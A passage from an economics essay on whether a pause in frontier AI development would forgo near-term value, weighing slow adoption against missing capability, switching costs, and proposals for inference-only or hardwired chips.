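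The new applications may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. People also have limited time for apps, so a better product might take users from a worse one, which would benefit those users without raising total use. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the value. Still, anyone who measured AI's benefit by the amount of code would have greatly overestimated it.

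### Hospitals, agencies, courts and schools

Public institutions need the same complementary investments as companies and have additional legal duties. Lu argues that health care, education and public administration resist productivity growth because they depend on human interaction. This dependence may explain why AI cannot replace a nurse at the bedside, but not why a hospital would be slow to use AI for appointment letters or billing.

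The need for regulatory approval is one reason hospitals are slow to adopt AI. The United States and the European Union generally regulate software that helps diagnose disease as a medical device, so its developer must produce evidence before selling it. The hospital then has to buy the software, check its security, connect it to patient records and train staff. A government agency usually has to invite competing bids for a large contract, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the agency signs. An agency that uses AI to decide on welfare benefits must also be able to give reasons to an applicant who appeals.

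Courts have less freedom to delegate, because the parties are entitled to a judge's decision and to a chance to answer the evidence. Lawyers have already submitted documents citing cases that chatbots invented. Schools have to protect children's data and find out whether a tool helps pupils learn or just does their exercises for them.

Some of these delays protect people by giving somebody a real chance to discover a fault before it causes harm. For example, a trial on a hospital's own patients might reveal that a program misses tumours in images from an older scanner. Other delays only add time, such as a three-month wait for a purchasing committee's next meeting. One procedure can contain both kinds of delay. If ten hospitals each carry out the same security review of the same product, the first review protects patients and the other nine may add very little.

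Microsoft cites Ethan Mollick's argument that corporate IT rules and caution are the main bottleneck for AI. It agrees that unnecessary gatekeeping and endless pilot projects are obstacles, but disagrees about permissions and records of what agents have done. Keeping records may slow the first installation, but without them a company can't work out why an agent made a mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier.

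A hospital that needs four months to test a new model and another 11 to complete the paperwork would lose nothing for 15 months if a pause prevented a model's release today. If the government cut the paperwork to three months, patients would benefit from existing models sooner, but they would also begin to lose from the pause after seven months instead of 15.

Some legal duties permanently reduce the gains from AI rather than delaying them. A judge who must read every AI draft will still have to do so in ten years unless the law changes, so an estimate of the backlog should exclude the value lost to that reading.

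### What would count against a J-curve

The J-curve is compatible with any result if poor results mean that firms are investing and good results mean that the investment has paid off. Peck reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, claims American companies outside the technology sector have so far earned nothing from AI. His data show that companies in the S&P 500 index, excluding the seven largest technology firms, have raised neither their sales per employee nor their profit margins. Proponents of the J-curve can reply that these companies are still at the bottom of the curve.

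Slok's averages cannot show whether the J-curve is correct, because they combine companies that have reorganized their work with many that have only bought subscriptions. But the J-curve makes predictions that better data could contradict.

Unrecorded investment can explain missing output only if the investment is large enough. If a company's output per worker falls by 12 per cent while 5 per cent of its staff are redesigning work, the other 7 points are a real loss, like the losses in the factories. If a company has hardly reorganized, its flat results are not the start of a J-curve. This probably applies to many firms, since only about a fifth of AI users have redesigned whole workflows.

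The companies that reorganized first should also be the first to become more productive. Researchers could record now which firms rebuilt their work around AI in 2025, then compare them with similar firms in 2030. They would have to include companies that closed or gave up on AI to avoid repeating the survivor problem. They should also set the deadline in advance. Five years is arbitrary, though early adopters in manufacturing were growing faster within about four. If the early reorganizers are no more productive by then, the large payoff probably isn't coming, at least from the kind of AI they used. Danish workplaces that invested substantially in chatbots showed no effect on pay or hours after two years, but that is a short time, and profits or output could have risen without affecting either.

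In software, the gap between growth in commits and growth in releases should narrow as companies expand and improve their review and testing. If they do this and commits stay at 2.8 times their old level while releases stay at 1.3 times, then lack of review was not the main problem, and the extra code may never have been worth releasing.

Changes in AI spending would also test the J-curve. According to Slok, companies outside technology are pulling back from AI because they have not seen a return. If a firm cancels subscriptions its staff barely used, that is little evidence about the J-curve. If companies returned to their old methods after they had finished redesigning their work, that would be much stronger evidence against it, because they would have already made the investment and found the benefits too small to keep the new methods.

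If companies that reorganized in 2025 were clearly ahead in 2030, it might be because their investment had finally paid off, or because a model released in 2029 had made their new way of working worthwhile. Only the first would support the claim that companies could have made the same gains during a pause. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know which model each firm used and when it switched, information that was not available in the study of 802 developers.

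## Slow adoption or missing capability

Suppose two insurers make almost no use of AI to settle claims. The first has never tried a model that would do the work well. The second tried a model that got one claim in five wrong. The two look the same in surveys, but only the first has a backlog. Premise 2 is that most firms resemble the first insurer. If more of them resemble the second, the backlog is smaller than it seems.

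### Four views of what holds AI back

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that, outside coding, people who blame slow diffusion are making excuses for abilities the models lack. He borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes: highly skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, so an AI with the same skills could too. Companies should find the AI even easier to take on, because it could read all their files in minutes and they could run more copies of one that worked well, whereas hiring a person is always risky. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel infers that companies would gladly spend trillions on models as capable as these workers, and that AI developers earn far less because their models fall far short.

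Patel is most concerned about models' inability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could train a model to do that for one laboratory's slides, but most jobs involve a hundred small judgements a day, many of them specific to one workplace. People learn to make these judgements through experience and correction. Patel thinks models may need another five to ten years of progress to learn this way as well as people do.

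Patel's comparison shows that models can't yet replace most knowledge workers, but premise 2 concerns only the more limited help that existing models can give, and the comparison doesn't show that firms have taken up that help. A backlog of about 3 per cent of output is small compared with the wages of all knowledge workers. The comparison with immigrants also fits licensed professions badly, since a surgeon who moves abroad may wait years for permission to operate. Patel's view also weakens the case for a pause less than it first seems to. If full on-the-job learning is at least five years away, a two-year pause would forgo little of its value while the pause lasted, although it would delay that value later.

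Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions determine how quickly AI has transformative effects. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that these effects will take decades, and a later guide in their newsletter of the same name argues that benefits arrive when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan adds that slow adoption also slows invention. He argues that developers have already learned what they can from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which took decades. But much of that time went into making the cars safe enough to drive themselves, so the example also supports Patel's view.

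Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, blames employers for slow adoption. *The IT department* (Mollick, 2026) criticizes companies for treating AI as one more piece of business software to fit into existing processes. According to Hvylya, he thinks AI calls for wild experimentation, but the IT staff who then take charge of it have the job of minimizing risk. A year earlier, Mollick had written that existing systems offered larger gains than most people realized and that companies were not capturing them. Yet in Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick*, he also recalls that coding agents turned AI from a toy into a reason to change all coding sooner than he had expected, a change that came from better tools rather than bolder IT departments.

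Amodei thinks firms need time to adopt even a very good model, though much less than they needed for earlier technologies. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "powerful AI" that could work on a task for days or weeks as a good employee would, using the same screen, keyboard and internet connection and asking for clarification when necessary. In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one or two years away. A firm would need to rebuild much less around an AI like that.

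These views lead to different expectations about a model that is already on sale and about the release of a better one.

| View | Use of a model already on sale | Effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Levels off once people have found what it can do | Large if it adds a missing ability |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Grows for years or decades | Small at first |
| Mollick | Grows when employers loosen their rules | Small wherever the rules stay tight |
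| Amodei | Grows quickly | Starts another round of fast growth |

If capability is the limit, use should jump when a better model comes out, and spending should move to that model. But smooth growth in use would not prove that slow adoption is the limit. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI improves broadly and continuously, with little evidence of abrupt jumps on narrow sets of tasks. Use could therefore rise smoothly even if firms adopted every improvement immediately.

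### How quickly buyers change models

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of AI models from different companies. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use there from January to April 2025 and looked closely at three model releases. Use of each new model jumped and then steadied within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of rival models hardly changed.

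The customers who moved quickly to Claude 3.7 had already connected their software to a model, and OpenRouter let them switch to another with little extra work. Their speed is what we would expect if capability were the limit, but it shows how fast companies already using a model can upgrade. It is little evidence of how long a company takes to connect its software to a model for the first time.

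Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash spread just as fast without an obvious fall in the use of comparable models, so Fradkin thinks it may have greatly expanded the market. It was fast and good for its price but did not lead the capability benchmarks. High prices and slow responses therefore seem to have held back some use, and developers could keep reducing prices and increasing speed during a frontier training pause. His other example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also spread without clearly displacing rivals, but its first version was free, so its popularity is hard to interpret.

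OpenRouter covers only part of the market. Its customers disproportionately write software or run chatbots that play characters, and Fradkin's data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. Total use on the site grew from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion in those three months, so some of the apparent growth in the market may have come from developers who moved to OpenRouter from other services.

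Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They found frequent turnover among the leading models. More firms were using several models, but most still concentrated on one, which suggests that they were trying out the others.

A talk on the same research, Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, reports that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen while the average price customers pay has stayed fairly flat. Customers have apparently spent much of the saving on better models, which is good evidence that they value extra capability. But the speed of adoption also varied a lot by industry and firm size, even though every firm could buy much the same models. This suggests that differences between organizations also affect adoption.

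Some customers keep using old models after better ones appear. A developer who has tested a model in a product, adjusted the instructions to suit it and controlled its costs has a reason not to switch. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests this explanation for why older versions stay in use, but cautions that data from a single period can't establish it. Individuals have less to lose by switching. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small survey whose respondents were rather tech-savvy, 82 per cent of active users had used two or more AI assistants in the previous six months.

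### A fivefold rise in revenue

Anthropic's run rate, which is its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, or nearly 40 per cent a month. Over the same months, the Census Bureau's measure of American firms using AI hardly changed. Most of the new revenue must therefore have come from existing users who spent more, customers of rival developers, or people and firms outside the Census figures.

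Decades of gradual reorganization cannot produce growth like that. Better agents are a more plausible cause. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) dates their rise to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 and describes them as incredibly capable and as using very large numbers of tokens. Lower prices probably explain little of the increase. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent price cut raises use by slightly more than 10 per cent in the short run, which leaves total spending almost unchanged.

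Revenue is an imperfect measure of diffusion. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, told them that developers' revenue growth, among the fastest ever, suggested they were underestimating how fast AI was spreading. The reader conceded that models now generate more tokens for the same question and that some people pay for a chatbot they hardly use. Anthropic may also have taken business from competitors. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that revenue at the leading frontier companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025, so the market as a whole was already growing quickly.

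Hiring also seems to have responded to better agents. Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, estimates public companies' exposure to AI agents from how closely their share prices move with weekly use of agents on OpenRouter. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable version of Anthropic's coding agent, companies with one standard deviation more exposure had 4.7 per cent lower growth in job postings over six months. Exposure to AI use in general had no significant relation to postings once he controlled for exposure to agents.

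A response within six months fits Amodei's view better than the view that effects take decades. Still, share prices reflect what investors believe, and companies that investors associate with agents may have cut hiring for other reasons. Fewer job postings also do not measure how much value the agents created.

### Work with no organization to change

The best evidence of missing capability comes from tests that don't depend on how well an organization adopts AI. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as designing a ring, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. The agent gets the brief and the necessary files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent did acceptable work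 on 2.5 per cent of projects.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has 240 projects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Scale AI's analysis of the agents' failures found amateurish work in 46 per cent and incomplete work in 36 per cent. The agents already had everything they needed, so better permissions or an IT department more willing to take risks would not have helped.

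Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 8.3 per cent for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Neither organization yet lists a score for a newer model.

The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent is not all due to better models. For the newer tests, the Center used stronger harnesses and gave the agents more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 better shows the model's contribution, since both ran in Claude Code. However, the Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and Opus 4.8 only $50. Fable 5 costs more per token and needed the larger budget to finish most projects.

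At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, a client who spent the full $150 on every attempt would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The real cost would be lower because many attempts cost less than $150, but the client would also have to check every result. Companies are probably right not to hand whole projects like these to AI, so this work adds little to the backlog.

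However, the index is a poor guide to AI's value in an ordinary office. It includes many projects in 3D design, video and audio, and it counts an unfinished draft as a failure even if a professional could have completed it in half the usual time. It is also too easy in some ways. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in this and similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An agent that did them all could still fail in a job where nobody writes a complete brief.

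### The same programmers with better tools

METR's trial of experienced programmers also leaves out most organizational obstacles. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of early 2025 (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Tasks took the new developers an estimated 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved either group any time.

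METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than it measured. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. People who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task took. METR therefore considers the results only very weak evidence about how much the gains have grown.

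If the returning developers did get faster, the cause may have been better models, better harnesses or more practice. It was not a company reorganization. Practice would support premise 2, because developers could have kept gaining it during a pause. The experiments can't separate these causes. Based on its conversations with developers, METR believes AI was speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

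Anthropic's staff are an extreme case. They merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line of code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Whatever the exact figure, few companies have more expertise in AI or a stronger reason to use it, so Anthropic's models probably limited its earlier output more than reluctance to adopt them did.

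Epoch AI found a similar trend in the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a small but growing share of cases, a contributor's work for the day would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch used AI models to estimate these times, so the trend is more credible than the exact hours.

### What the harness adds

A new model and a new harness often arrive close together, so observers can easily credit the wrong one. In spring 2026, Thompson argued that Opus 4.5 became compelling because Anthropic had changed the Claude Code harness, not because of the model release itself. If so, engineers could have produced much of the improvement during a frontier training pause.

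Users sometimes find such improvements themselves. A Wall Street Journal column quoted in Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* describes how users of Claude Code found a way to make it produce finished programs without human intervention. The column calls the programs bug-free, which seems doubtful for software of any size, but the discovery needed no new model. Mollick called it an example of capability overhang.

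Thompson's observation is limited, though, because nobody has shown that the improved Claude Code would have been as useful with a much older model. An agent that makes a mistake every ten steps will rarely finish a long task, however good its tools are. The Remote Labor Index also suggests that the model matters a great deal, since Fable 5 succeeded on nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same type of harness, though with more money.

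By September, Thompson was less sure that customers need a harness made by the model's developer. He had built one himself, with difficulty, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had told him that the company was moving to a harness that works with many models. If outsiders can build good harnesses, improvement during a pause would not depend on a few laboratories.

### Why a better model is easier to adopt

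A more reliable model reduces the checking and redesign a firm needs, so slow adoption and missing capability are linked, although the debate often treats them as rival explanations. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 simple claims a year, each of which takes a clerk 10 minutes. If a model settles the claims instead, a clerk can check each one in 4 minutes, always spots a mistake, and then handles that claim by hand. If nobody checks the claims, each mistake takes an hour to put right later. The table shows the average staff time per claim with two models, one that gets 90 per cent of claims right and one that gets 99 per cent right.

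| | 90% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk checks every claim | 5.0 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| Clerk checks one claim in ten | 5.9 minutes | 1.0 minute |

With the less reliable model, the insurer should check every claim, and it still saves about 830 staff hours a year. With the better one, it can check one in ten and save about 1,500. If redesigning the department takes 2,000 staff hours, the insurer recovers those hours in 2.4 years with the first model and 1.3 years with the second. If the better model can also do half of the redesign work, the 1.3 years falls to about eight months. All these figures are invented, and they exclude the cost of the AI itself.

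An insurer that wants its money back within two years would reject the 90 per cent model and adopt the 99 per cent one. If surveyed before the better model came out, its managers could truthfully say that the cost of reorganizing was holding them back. But the company's later adoption of the better model would show that missing capability had also been holding it back, so Premise 2 would fail for this company.

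A similar overlap explains part of the disagreement between Microsoft and Patel. Microsoft advises companies to write instructions for their agents. These instructions make up for what Patel would call a missing ability, because a person would learn most of what they contain without a manual. Writing them takes a lot of work, much of which would be unnecessary if the model could learn on the job.

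Developers also use people to make up for abilities their models lack. The economist Raghuram Rajan writes in Mint that Anthropic has launched a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. Anthropic evidently thinks skilled people can get more value from the models it already sells. This supports premise 2, but engineers are scarce and expensive, and small companies may have to wait for models they can use with less expert help.

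### Coding, offices, regulated work and robots

Capability has most clearly been the limit in coding. Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, they can undo a bad change, and most already use new tools readily. The heaviest users switch to better models within weeks, so a pause would hold back their coding almost from the start. The shortage of human reviewers would limit how much finished software they lost, however. Programmers at more cautious firms still have much to gain from existing agents.

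In other office work, both causes matter. Rajan reports that some early adopters have bots that negotiate contracts and match invoices to deliveries, but his own bank has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a failed transfer. He thinks mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that the capabilities they can use are still modest. The MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies in industries such as insurance, finance and retail. Many used AI to speed up tedious steps that kept workers from tasks they valued more, or to give one person the combined knowledge of several experts. Existing models can often do this acceptably, so companies that have not tried it probably have a backlog.

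Premise 2 is strongest in regulated work. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI spreads especially slowly where mistakes endanger people, and Basis Point Insight reports that many systems there still rely on decades-old statistical tools. If a hospital has not yet adopted software much simpler than a language model, the next frontier model is unlikely to change its practice within a year or two. A more reliable model could eventually pass safety tests that existing ones fail, but the hospital would need time to run them.

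Physical work has almost no backlog, because existing language models can't do most of it. Patel notes that people can do useful work by operating current robots remotely after very little practice, so he thinks the main obstacle is the robots' control software. Developers are collecting examples from many homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry. Premise 2 is false here, but a pause would forgo near-term value only if better models would have made robots useful before the pause ended.

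## Whether adoption would continue during a pause

Rodriguez states premise 3 in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, writing that if developers stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, businesses could keep finding new uses for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is harder to say whether they would do so as quickly as before, because a pause would change what firms expect they can buy next year, how much today's models improve, what those models cost to run, and how easily anyone can raise the money to install them.

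### Waiting for the next version

Expectations of rapid progress can slow the spread of products already on sale. People who expect a much better phone in the autumn, for example, often keep their old one through the summer. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers of innovations in many markets behave the same way, because expected improvements strongly influence them. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled how firms decide whether to adopt a technology when they expect it to improve, and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument.

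Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, derived a rule that a firm should buy when the best technology on sale exceeds the one it has by more than a certain threshold, and otherwise wait. They also claimed that the threshold rises when technology changes faster, so firms hold out for bigger improvements. Kornish (1999), in *On optimal replacement thresholds with technological expectations*, found an error in the proof of that second claim. So we can't assume that slower progress would always make firms buy sooner.

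Suppose a firm plans five years ahead and values a dollar in the fifth year as much as a dollar today. Integrating a model into its work costs 10. Once integrated, today's model would yield 4 a year, and a better one, due in a year, would yield 6.

| Choice | Value from the models | Integration and switching | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now and keep today's model | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year for the better model | 24 | 10 | 14 |
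| Adopt now, then pay 10 again to switch | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| Adopt now, then pay 1 to switch | 28 | 11 | 17 |

If switching to a newer model costs as much as starting from scratch, the firm waits. A five-year pause would remove its reason for waiting, so it would adopt now. It would get 4 instead of nothing in the first year, but 4 instead of 6 in every later year, and its total would fall from 14 to 10. Over the first three years, the models would yield 12 either way. The pause would look like a success in adoption statistics, because the firm would start using AI a year earlier.

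If switching costs only 1 unit, the firm adopts now with or without a pause, because adopting now beats waiting whenever the switch costs less than the 4 units that today's model earns in the meantime. The pause therefore doesn't speed up adoption, and it cuts the firm's total from 17 to 10.

A short pause could even prolong the wait. Suppose that switching costs the firm 10 and a pause delays the better model by six months. Waiting 18 months for it would net 11, still more than the 10 from adopting now, so the firm would go without AI for an extra half-year. The firm would adopt immediately only if it expected a delay of more than eight months. If managers expected the government to give up after a few months, they might keep waiting even if the pause lasted for years.

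Some firms might stop preparing for AI. Suppose today's model would yield only 1.5 a year, and switching to the better one costs 1. In a five-year pause, the firm would lose 2.5 by adopting, so it wouldn't adopt. Without a pause, it would adopt now and switch later, for a net gain of 14.5, slightly more than the 14 from waiting. Such a firm tidies its data and sorts out permissions mainly to be ready for the next model. I think this is the most serious way premise 3 could fail, because the firm would no longer have a reason to adopt existing AI even though it could still use it.

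### Which firms have a reason to wait

Surveys of AI use rarely ask managers whether they are holding out for a better model, so the evidence is indirect. Developers who buy models through OpenRouter switch within weeks, which suggests that switching is easy for them. It may soon be as easy for larger customers. Thompson quotes Satya Nadella as saying that Microsoft's harness will rotate through Microsoft's own models, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and any open-weight model, including those that customers have fine-tuned. A business that uses such a product doesn't have to integrate AI again whenever a better model comes out. Nadella was describing his own company's product, though, and Thompson notes that it took a while to match the description.

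Redesigned work is more expensive to change. An insurer whose clerks check every claim would have to rewrite its procedures and find the clerks other work to get the full benefit of a model that needs checking only one time in ten. The cheap switch in the table therefore probably fits chatbots and coding tools, while the expensive one is closer to rebuilding a whole department. Many organizations have not redesigned whole workflows. Some may be waiting for models to change less often, but organizational barriers would be enough to explain the delay.

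Maya Mikhailov told PYMNTS that most enterprise customers don't use the newest models. That is evidence against the idea that many companies are waiting for better models, since a company that hasn't upgraded to the best model on sale is unlikely to be waiting for the next one. But she was talking about companies that already buy AI, and waiting would be most common among those that don't.

Fear of attack also discourages adoption, and a pause might reduce that fear. Ben Colman, who runs the security company Reality Defender, told PYMNTS that new AI capabilities turn up in attacks on bank contact centres about three to six months after release, while defence moves "at the speed of procurement". During a pause, criminals would keep finding new uses for existing models, but the threat would change more slowly. Banks would have time to buy protection, and might then trust agents with more of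 their own work.

### What developers could still improve

In the five-year example, today's model yields the same amount every year. Developers would probably improve real models during a pause through post-training and harnesses.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and three co-authors reviewed techniques of this kind, including better prompts, access to tools and ways of choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The gains were measured on particular benchmarks, so we can't multiply them together to predict how useful a model would become at work.

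More recent gains from post-training and the Claude Code harness support the same conclusion, but developers made them while new base models kept coming out. No developer has spent five years improving a single base model, and the easiest improvements would presumably come first.

Even modest progress on existing models would reduce what adopters lose from a pause. Suppose post-training and better harnesses add 0.5 a year to what any model yields after its release. The firm that adopts at the start of the pause would then net 15 instead of 10. Without a pause, it would still wait for the better model, which would improve too, and would net 17. The pause would reduce its net gain by 2 units instead of 4.

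Proposals differ in how much of this improvement they would allow. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a ban on training runs above a set amount of computation. Running existing systems would remain legal, but governments would restrict research that increases general-purpose capabilities. An insurer could presumably still fine-tune a model on its own claims. A general method for making agents more reliable, which is what many adopters would want most, might be illegal.

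AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter stopgap rule that might require companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside users. Post-training would stop while the rule lasted. Read literally, the rule would also stop developers from running their own agents to write a better harness, although their customers could still do so. Adopters would therefore get more computing power but fewer improvements.

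Adoption during a pause also depends on how well inspectors can enforce the rules, because post-training is easier to hide than a big pre-training run. A government that can't distinguish permitted post-training from the forbidden kind may ban both. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a scheme that would give American and Chinese inspectors physical access to AI companies and read-only access to their messages, work logs, code and computing records. It argues that the inspectors could then probably verify limits on post-training. If so, governments could write a narrower ban and leave developers free to make improvements that help customers without advancing the frontier.

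Some plans aim to speed up adoption. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government first specify when automated AI research would pose severe risks. Companies that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. This could make adoption faster than it would otherwise be. But companies can move money between these activities more easily than they can move skills, and someone who is good at designing training runs may not be good at reorganizing a claims department.

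### Chips freed from training

Most chips that train frontier models can also run them. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus, that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. During a pause, developers could use chips like these to serve customers.

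Suppose a developer uses 40 per cent of its chips to serve customers and 60 per cent for training and research. If it used them all to serve customers, it could supply 2.5 times as much inference. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimated that each 1 per cent price cut raises use by roughly 1.1 per cent. If this holds for much larger changes, the developer would have to cut its price by 57 per cent to sell all the extra inference. Its revenue would rise by only 9 per cent, so it might prefer to sell less at a higher price. If customers already want more than it can supply, it could sell much of the extra inference without cutting its price.

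Cheaper inference would help firms for which AI is too expensive. It would also help those for which AI is not quite reliable enough, since they could afford to run a model several times and compare the answers, or have a second agent criticize the first one's work. More computing power can therefore make up for some missing capability without further training. Cheaper inference would do little for a hospital that is waiting for a security review.

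However, growing computing power also makes a pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two leading AI powers. Even if both comply, their stocks of computing power keep growing, so as the pause goes on, a country that secretly resumed training would need less time to pass the frozen frontier. In the model, cooperation can be sustained through month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring is halved, but it can't be sustained at all if that cost is doubled. These results depend on assumed payoffs, and a faster response to cheating or verified commitments on safety could extend the agreement. But the AI Futures Project's Plan A has a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, nearly twice as long as 31.8 months. If firms doubted that a pause would last, those with high switching costs would have a reason to keep delaying adoption.

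### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause," which would let computing power for existing models grow without adding to the capacity to train new ones. Berkeley professors Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarize the paper for newspaper readers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, and Mint carries an English version.

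Under their plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run approved models quickly but be impractical for training new ones. Governments would phase out the old chips once there were enough new ones. Until then, inspectors would have to find and register the old chips and check that nobody was training on them. The professors think governments could control chip production because it depends on so few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on one German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, though the version that Fithian and Holliday described to Nautilus assumes that the United States and China both want it.

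Some of the new chips could have a single model built into them. An ordinary chip uses most of its power fetching the model's weights from memory, according to *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025). That paper's design avoids this by fixing the weights in the chip's metal wiring. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this removes only part of the energy used in inference, because the chip must still move data that change with every conversation, such as the stored results of processing earlier text. The saving would therefore probably be smaller for agents that read long documents than for a chatbot that answers short questions.

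Chips of this kind already exist. *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026) cites reports that a chip from the company Taalas, with the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 built in, produces up to 17,000 tokens a second. It also cites reports that AMD bought Taalas in August 2026. Because that version of Llama is small, the chip doesn't show that anyone could build a frontier model into a chip at a reasonable cost.

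Eichengreen and his co-authors say that the rapid turnover of frontier models limits the appeal of chips designed for a single model. The chipmaker has the same problem as the firm that waits for a better model. Suppose it spends 100 on designing a chip that then saves 10 a month in running costs. If customers move to a newer model after six months, the project loses 40, but if they stay for two years, it gains 140. A pause would make customers more likely to stay, so these chips might become worth designing and existing AI might become cheaper to run.

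This benefit would take time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, and warns that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. If factories stopped making training-capable chips before the replacements were ready, adopters would have to share the chips already installed. In the earlier example, moving all of these to inference multiplied supply by 2.5. If demand at a given price doubled every year, it would absorb that increase in about 16 months, and prices would then rise until new chips arrived. A two-year pause of this kind could end before any of the cheap hardware reached adopters.

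A built-in model is also hard to improve. If a hospital finds a fault in the model, it can't run a corrected version on the same chip unless the designers left part of the model adjustable. The professors suggest "scientific preserves", under international control, where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared work. Researchers there could perhaps develop improved models, but customers with the old model built into their hardware would need new chips to run them.

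### Prices without new small models

The price of a given capability falls partly because developers distill large models into smaller ones. A frontier training pause would allow distillation to continue, but a wider freeze or a rule that reserved all computing power for inference would stop it. A hardwired pause would make distillation increasingly difficult as the old chips disappeared.

Prices could then fall only through cheaper chips, more efficient software for running models, or lower profit margins. Suppose that over two years new small models would cut the price of a task to a fifth, and better chips and software would halve it. A task that costs $1 today would cost 10 cents with both and 50 cents without the small models. I invented these proportions, and Ramp's record of falling token prices doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Prices would probably keep falling under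 a freeze, but more slowly.

Prices might not fall at all if developers faced too little competition. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that developers of frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their position. If several companies had equally good models when the pause began, they might compete harder on price, since none could win customers with a better model. But if one model was clearly the best, its owner would not have to worry about a better one during the pause. Governments could limit that power by regulating prices or making the weights open.

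### Paying for deployment

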